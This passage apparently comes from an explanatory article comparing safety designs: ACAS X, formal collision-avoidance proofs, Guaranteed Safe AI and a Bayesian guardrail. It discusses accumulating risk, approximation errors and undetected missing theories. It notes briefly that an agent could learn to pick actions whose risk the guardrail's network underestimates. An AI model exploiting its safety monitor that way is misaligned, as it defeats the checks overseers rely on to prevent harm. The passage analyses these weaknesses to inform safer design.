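Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because the risks added up over 25 steps. Risks also add up with a shield that has no risk budget.

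With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. A realistic system would need a neural network to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors among their open problems. For example, the agent could learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, as in the optimiser's curse.

### What each design takes on trust

The designs differ in which uncertainties they average over and which they guard against in the worst case.

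| Design | Averages over | Takes the worst case over | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X table | Movements of both aircraft | Nothing | The estimated probabilities and the scores |
| Proofs of 2015 and 2016 | Nothing | Compliant responses by the pilot | The intruder flies straight |
| Proofs of 2021 | Nothing | The intruder's manoeuvres | The limits on those manoeuvres, and a suitable response by the pilot |
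| Guaranteed Safe AI | Chance, where the model has probabilities | Human behaviour, if modelled as a set | The model covers every relevant effect, and the specification is right |
| Bayesian guardrail | Chance within each theory | Plausible theories | The true theory is on the list with a high enough prior |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check during use than others. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a backup system if they appear. This could work for an intruder that turns, because the turn is visible before the intruder arrives.

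A theory missing from the Bayesian guardrail's list is harder to detect. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the listed theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall. If harm is rare, those theories can predict nearly everything else correctly and still give harm a probability of zero, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.
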